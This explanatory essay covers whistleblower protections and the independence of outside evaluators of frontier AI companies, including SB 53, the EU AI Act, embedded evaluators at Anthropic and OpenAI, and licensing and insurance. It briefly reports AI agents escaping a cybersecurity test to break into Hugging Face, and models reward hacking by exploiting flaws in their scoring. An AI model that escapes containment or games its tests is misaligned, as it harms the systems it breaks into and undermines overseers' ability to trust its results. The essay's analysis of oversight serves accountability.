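Section 806 protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended it to employees of a public company's private contractors, including its accountants. A junior auditor at a captured audit firm can therefore claim this protection too.

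Suppose an accountant would lose $450,000 in pay if her company fired her, and she thinks there is a 40% chance it would fire her for reporting a fraud. Reporting would then cost her $180,000 on average. If legal protections gave her an even chance of winning all of that money back in court, the average cost would fall to $90,000. With a 4% chance of winning, it would still be about $173,000.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that her tip leads the SEC to collect $20 million. Her award would then be between $2 million and $6 million, so the expected value of reporting is $100,000 to $300,000. The low end would not cover her risk without some help from the courts, but the high end easily would. This calculation leaves out how much she may want to stop the fraud or hate the thought of betraying her colleagues.

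### How retaliation claims have fared

An employee who wants to use section 806 must first complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) found that, in decisions from the law's first three years, only 3.6% of employees won at OSHA, and 6.5% of those who appealed won before an administrative judge.

Some of these employees surely had weak cases, and others settled. But Moberly found that officials often read the law narrowly and rejected claims on legal grounds, for instance because an employee had missed the 90-day deadline or worked for a subsidiary of the public company. In 2010, Congress doubled the deadline and made clear that the law covers subsidiaries.

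The Dodd-Frank Act has its own rule against retaliation, which lets whistleblowers go directly to court and seek double back pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, tried to use it after the company fired him. He had reported suspected violations of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the rule protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Employees who warn their managers first therefore have weaker protection than those who go straight to the SEC.

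*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) made retaliation cases easier for whistleblowers to win. The law required Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, to certify that his published research reflected his own views. He said that leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to slant it, and that UBS fired him after he told his supervisor. The Supreme Court held, again unanimously, that an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

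This matters because employers seldom write down an illegal motive. But it did not end Murray's case. A jury had awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, and in February 2025, 13 years after he lost the job, an appeals court threw out the verdict for a second time because of how the judge had worded the jury instructions.

### Does whistleblowing deter misconduct?

Companies seem to behave better after an employee complains. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, studied complaints that employees filed with OSHA under section 806. Compared with similar companies, those named in the complaints became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years.

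The result measures the effect of complaints, not of the law that protects the people who make them. The companies may also have been at their worst in the year of the complaint and would have improved anyway. The comparison with similar companies reduces this problem but can't remove it.

*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when unemployment benefits became more generous. Benefits soften the loss of a job whatever the reason, so they may protect a whistleblower more reliably than a lawsuit she will probably lose.

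*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used records from a company that runs internal hotlines for other firms. It found that firms whose employees used the hotline more later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. A busy hotline can therefore be a good sign, though it may just reflect a well-run company. Having a hotline also doesn't guarantee reports, since nobody used KPMG's to report the sharing of exam answers.

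The evidence on rewards is stronger because it comes closer to an experiment. US appeals courts have disagreed about how to apply the False Claims Act, so some rulings made it easier for whistleblowers to collect a reward in one region but not elsewhere. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied these rulings in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, using confidential records of whistleblower lawsuits. They found that when financial incentives grew, whistleblowers filed more suits, the government investigated for longer, and a larger share of suits ended in a settlement or with the government joining the case.

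### What about false reports?

An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work might file a complaint so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. Another might exaggerate, hoping for a reward. Even honest people misread what they see. An investigation takes up a company's time and damages its reputation even when the company has done nothing wrong.

Overseers receive a lot of useless tips. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Sorting them takes staff, but an unfounded tip earns its sender nothing, because the SEC pays only out of penalties it has collected. Section 806 also protects only people who reasonably believe the company broke the rules, so it doesn't cover anyone who deliberately lies.

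Dey and colleagues found that the average lawsuit became stronger as rewards grew, which suggests that larger rewards didn't mainly attract opportunists. A larger share of the suits ended in settlements. A settlement doesn't prove guilt, since a company may pay to end a weak case, but the government also joined a larger share of the suits, and it has little reason to join weak ones.

When rewards rise with the size of the penalty, an employee may also gain by waiting while the fraud grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. If an employee reports internally first and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the internal report's date as the filing date, which partly makes up for the ruling in *Digital Realty*.

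### Dangers that break no law

An accountant who finds false accounts can report them as illegal, but an AI researcher who believes her company is about to release a dangerous system may be unable to name a law that forbids it. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and nearly all states protect only reports of legal violations (New York is an exception).

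Confidentiality agreements widen the gap. AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as the design of their systems and weaknesses an attacker could use. But OpenAI also asked departing employees never to criticise it. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

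In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, and Senator Chuck Grassley raised this in a 1 August letter to its chief executive, Sam Altman (Grassley, 2024). The SEC forbids agreements that stop people from contacting it, but its remit is securities law, so an employee worried about an unsafe test would still need someone else to tell.

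### What the new AI laws cover

California and the European Union now have whistleblower rules for AI, and Congress has a bill.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | Which concerns | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks, and violations of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, and colleagues in similar roles with power to investigate |
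| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Protection since 2 August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels and public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in May 2025, still pending in August 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Government bodies and people inside the company |

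SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and tell them every month what has happened to their reports. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company faces the same burden of proof as UBS did in Murray's case.

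The whistleblower protections in California's AI law leave out most of a company's staff. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The 50-person threshold also excludes many serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it would have been unclear whether the law protected an employee who foresaw this and told the government. She might have had a claim under SB 53's other protection, which covers reports that a developer has violated the law. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so she could have reported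 that OpenAI was not following its own. But she would have had to know the framework well enough to identify the violation.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers more people. It protects anyone with reasonable grounds to believe their report is true, and an employer who dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, but the directive's protection did not extend to breaches of the AI Act until August 2026. For those nine months, people could report a breach without being sure the law would protect them. The directive works through the laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to someone dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

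The American bill, which Grassley introduced, would close the largest gap, because it would not require employees to identify a broken law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The next month Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026).

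Congress could also weaken existing protection. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would override them too (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Depending on the final wording, either might remove SB 53's whistleblower rules, and employees would then depend on whatever Congress put in their place.

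### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped run a programme that set out the case for considering OpenAI's systems safe.

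OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It later said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns, according to an internal memo.

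The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders, and that OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak worked on it. They also deny leaking a story to the news site The Information about AI designs that are harder to monitor. They say the story undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such designs.

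Their individual accounts differ.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed, and he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
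- Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, and told the executive within minutes.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Disappearing messages may suggest an attempt to hide a leak, but people who work on security also use them routinely. Such messages also leave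 both sides with less evidence.

Neither side disputes that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that they worked on safety, or that Korbak's job included talking to METR. They disagree about what the researchers shared, whether the rules at the time allowed it, and why OpenAI fired them. OpenAI may have a good case that it can't make public without revealing the information it wants to protect. But because it won't give details, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair or the stated reasons were a pretext, and its remaining staff can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe.

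Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, the letter also says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. The letter takes this account from the New York Times. If it is right, insiders noticed the problem before any outside evaluator arrived, and their internal warning was not enough.

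### Would any of these laws protect them?

The law probably does not protect the researchers for what they told outsiders. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, explains that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knows of no law that covers disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. SB 53 does not list such organisations among the people an employee may tell, and the proposed federal bill would not clearly help either. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act concerns fraud, which the researchers have not alleged.

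They might have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. All three worked on safety, so they could plausibly count as covered employees under SB 53. Balesni says he discussed the loss of monitoring with board members and senior executives. He would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, and that his warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could still win by proving that it would have fired him anyway for breaking its information rules. Neither side has published anything that settles either question.

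Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups. A company could not keep its secrets if any employee could send documents to an outside organisation of their choice. This argument is weaker for an evaluator that the company has invited in and bound to confidentiality. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids a company's officers to mislead its auditor, because an audit is unreliable if the auditor hears only what managers want it to hear. AI evaluators also depend on candid answers, and a law could protect employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions without protecting leaks to anyone else.

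## How independent are the outside evaluators of AI companies?

Outside evaluators have often tested AI models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a new model internally long before the public does. The danger then depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and a test of the finished model reveals little about that.

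In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. These evaluators would see how the company works day to day, but they might also grow close to the people they assess, and a company that had invited them in could ask them to leave.

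### What the two companies have agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, the architecture of its models. It says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak a design by accident, and because the design seldom matters for judging risk. The team works under a binding contract and keeps its work separate from the rest of METR.

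Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels, and METR is the only one at the top. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question with whatever information Anthropic chooses to provide and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At the two higher levels, Anthropic can't block publication. It can still remove certain categories of information, such as confidential intellectual property, and has the final say on what belongs in them. The evaluator can publish its view of whether a removal was justified.

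OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with pilots involving four organisations.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert human control, and will ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. The two have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
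- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
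| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can remove from reports | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
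| What the evaluator can say about the limits | What access it really had, and whether removals were justified | How removals affected its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. They can take disagreements with OpenAI to its executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

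The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. If Transluce found the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in in an unreleased model, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. Outsiders would not know whether the committee had acted on the warning.

Apollo Research's team can speak freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence against it. OpenAI had dismissed the employee who served as METR's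 technical contact weeks earlier, for disputed reasons, so its staff may already have been cautious.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

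In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But he thinks the terms fall short of what Altman pledged in September. They may satisfy the weaker White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It expects a fuller assessment early in 2027, which will better show whether the pilots are a first step or a substitute for the original pledge.

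### Government testers and European rules

Governments also test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known example, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Taxpayers fund both, so neither loses a client over a harsh finding. But both have relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and without legal powers, a government tester can lose access much as a private one can.

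Public and private evaluators are also less separate than they look. METR says that the British institute is one of its funders and partners, and that METR has a small contract to help the European Union's AI Office assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. Governments gain expertise this way, but it would be awkward for either body to become METR's overseer while depending on its advice.

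The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this testing if a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator, so the code keeps part of the auditee-pays model.

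The AI Act itself gives the AI Office stronger powers. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access that may include the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office needs a reason to use these powers, such as gaps in the information the company provided or a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must also explain each demand and set a deadline, which gives the company advance notice.

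### Who chooses and who pays?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all their embedded evaluators themselves. The financial arrangements vary more. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses them from employees of leading AI companies. Transluce takes no fee for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing, equipment and workspace.

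Apollo Research takes a different view in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market-rate fee, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to please the client, but an evaluator may still want to please the client in the hope of another contract.

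Working for free doesn't guarantee independence either. Suppose an evaluator values another year inside a company at $2 million, because donors are more willing to support an organisation with unusual access. If an honest but harsh report cuts its chance of another invitation from 90% to 60%, the report costs it $600,000 in expectation, even though the company has never paid it anything. In the first section's inequality, s is still negative. Donors who value tough reports may counter this pressure, but they could also tempt the evaluator to exaggerate dangers.

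Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic considers this the wrong long-term arrangement. It would prefer a fund with several contributors, or government money, but neither exists yet.

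Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a joint group to help large companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture profits when its clients adopt Claude, so it has a reason to hope that Claude passes its tests. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits this kind of side business for auditors but does not apply to AI evaluators.

The Gujarat experiment supports Anthropic's preference for outside funding, but the plants there also lost the power to choose their auditors. A common fund would achieve less if AI companies could still pick their evaluators.

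### Which other safeguards exist?

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It says evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept rewards tied to their findings. It also says companies should let evaluators see what the companies' own senior risk assessors see, and should not sue or defund evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter would allow companies to remove information from reports only temporarily and only to protect specific interests, such as privacy, security and intellectual property. OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information" is broader.

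The letter also points to AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which an evaluator should work. Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were among the first to use it, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. Publishing the terms in a common format makes it easier to see which company restricts its evaluators most. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and the people behind it have a stake in it. The letter's signatories include the head of Transluce, a member of METR's policy staff and Miles Brundage, who runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing.

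| Safeguard | Status in late 2026 | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the evaluator | Absent | Each company picks its own |
| Someone else pays | Partly in force | METR and Transluce take no fees, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
| No other business with the company | Proposed | The open letter asks for it |
| No shares in the company | Promised | Anthropic states it as a condition of independence, and Apollo Research takes anyone with a financial interest off the job |
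| Cooling-off period | Promised | OpenAI's protocols include such periods, but no federal law requires them |
| Rotation | Absent | Some pilots are short, but the company helps decide whether to renew them |
| Unannounced inspection | Absent | The EU can demand access, with notice |
| An overseer of the evaluators | Proposed | Connecticut is setting up a pilot, and a bill in Congress would require licensed auditors |

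The rule on shares matters more in AI than it might elsewhere, because AI companies pay staff much of their wages in shares. A former employee who becomes an evaluator may still own a large stake in her old company. Apollo Research's approach deals with this by keeping her off that company's evaluation while still letting her work on others.

Surprise inspection is harder to arrange. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 were produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An evaluator can test any released model without asking, but it needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the company's monitoring.

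Having a team present every day partly makes up for this, since a company can't easily stage its behavior for continuous inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand a company that tries to deceive its auditor. A six-week pilot with a known start date belongs near the lower end.

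Evaluators could also make a planned visit less predictable by choosing at random which transcripts to read. If 1% of the transcripts in an archive show a model cheating, a random draw of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one. If the company chooses the transcripts, the evaluator has no such assurance. The evaluator would need access to the whole archive and would have to be able to recognise cheating.

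### Why rotation and long waits are expensive here

Auditors can rotate because there are thousands of them. Far fewer people know how to test whether an advanced AI model is hiding something, and many of them work for the companies that need testing. If every evaluator had to leave a company after two years, most of the replacements would come from other companies' evaluation teams. Rotation would then send people who know one company's secrets to its rivals. Anthropic kept its architecture from METR because of this risk.

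New evaluators also need time to learn how a company trains its models and where it keeps its records, and the models may change before they finish. If evaluators are replaced often, every team's knowledge could always be out of date.

The short pilots at OpenAI also lack the main benefit of rotation, because OpenAI may invite the evaluators back. Transluce hopes to return in 2027, so it still has future work to lose.

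A cooling-off period would have similar drawbacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. If evaluators had to wait a year before joining any company they had evaluated, everyone who worked on that report would have been unable to take jobs at four of the largest employers in the field during that time. Some would have refused the work, and those left might have been the people no AI company wanted to hire.

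A less burdensome rule could have an evaluator step back from work on a company as soon as she starts talking to it about a job, then wait a few months on full pay before moving. Such a rule would also need to limit what she can still read, because Cynthia Holder leaked information after her recusal from inspections of KPMG. An evaluation group could also replace a team's leader but keep the other members, and have a second group review the work. This would keep most of the team's knowledge while bringing in someone with less reason to defend earlier judgements.

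### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator and a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges makes four main objections.

- METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside.
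- METR had about 35 employees, and Gyges thought only a tiny fraction worked directly on evaluating models. Anthropic has thousands of staff.
- METR refuses cash but accepts free use of the companies' models, which could be worth millions of dollars.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off, and later funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant that money for METR, but admits to having no proof.

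The objection about staff numbers is weaker than it was. In October METR placed six people at Anthropic, about a sixth of the staff that Gyges counted, and its website lists 25 technical employees apart from its leaders. That is enough people to investigate particular questions in depth, but not to keep track of everything a company of Anthropic's size does, especially as METR is now also working at OpenAI.

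METR's defenders can reply that evaluators need a company's cooperation to get deep access. No American law obliges an AI company to let evaluators read its internal records, so an evaluator that refused to cooperate would see only what the public sees. The people with the right skills have often worked or studied alongside those they evaluate, and someone from outside the field might miss a problem that they would recognise. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

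These replies justify using METR, but they don't make it independent in the way the law requires an accountant to be. Even in good faith, evaluators who share the outlook of the company's own safety researchers may also overlook the same dangers. Using several evaluators from different backgrounds would help more than a stricter contract with one, provided they can publish their disagreements, as the open letter asks.

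METR's reports give some evidence of how it behaves in practice. In October it reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk that its models might act against human intentions in high-stakes settings. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and only slightly because of Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. 春夏冬 notes that Anthropic had the right to veto this review, which METR had taken on before the new terms, but did not remove anything from it.

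In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly double the historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times that rate. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

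Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR was allowed to say that evidence was missing and describe it in general terms, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

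A thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish these criticisms, but none of them stopped Anthropic from selling a model. SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, drawing on 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions, and it also agreed with the company's main conclusions. Both evaluators may have been right that the risks were low. A harder test of independence will come when an evaluator thinks a company should delay a valuable product and the company disagrees, because D, the company's gain from a favourable report, will then be much larger.

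Even an honest evaluator can only inform people. METR's contract lets it publish a warning but leaves the decision to Anthropic, whereas a bank supervisor can order a bank to change what it is doing. Amodei's comparison with bank supervision is therefore fair about where the evaluators sit but misleading about their authority.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers?

Several American proposals would make voluntary evaluation mandatory without creating a large new regulator. Under the most popular design, a government sets safety goals and licenses private companies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether AI developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", would make developers pay for this oversight. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and can update their standards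 faster than a legislature can change a law.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, describes how far such proposals have progressed.

| Place | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
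| California | SB 813 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited private body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
| Connecticut | The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it | Became law in spring 2026 as a pilot lasting several years |
| Virginia | A state commission will study the idea | Under study |

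Licensing would give evaluators the overseer they now lack. An agency that could withdraw a licence for false reports would raise F, the penalty for dishonesty, and reports to federal officials would make it harder for a company to hide bad results. But in these designs the developer would typically still select and pay its verifier, so verifiers would compete for clients. That competition can reward leniency even where the government licenses every tester, as New York's emissions tests show.

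The companies also have a say in the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers a leaked draft bill by Anthropic stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would override so much state law. Proposing legislation is a normal part of politics, and Anthropic knows things about AI that legislators need to learn. But Anthropic would also be measured under the rules it is trying to shape, and the rules of measurement are the highest of the four steps.

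The essay proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, and a careless assessment misses this risk. An insurer that covered the whole loss and charged nothing for the risk would lose $5 million a year on average. A verifier that made the same mistake would keep its fee, and probably its client. The developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose its own money by being lenient.

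Insurance would also change who hires the evaluators. An insurer could pay METR or Apollo Research to find out whether a model was safe, and it would have a reason to want an accurate answer. The developer would still have to give the evaluators access, but an insurer could refuse to cover a company that didn't.

Insurers' incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $99 billion. Insurers also price most risks from long records of past claims, and they have no such record for catastrophes caused by AI. They may set premiums too low or refuse cover. If they refuse, a government that has made insurance compulsory would have to choose between halting the developers and insuring them itself.

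## Which safeguards still work when the party being measured is an AI system?

Outside evaluators check AI companies, but much of what they examine is the behaviour of AI models, which also game their measures. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score from a program or another model, so a model that passes a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it learns to exploit such flaws. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task.

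A model has no salary, career or licence to lose, so some safeguards designed for people may not work on it. But overseers can do things to a model that they can't do to a person, such as copying it and running the same test a thousand times.

### Does gaming escalate in AI systems?

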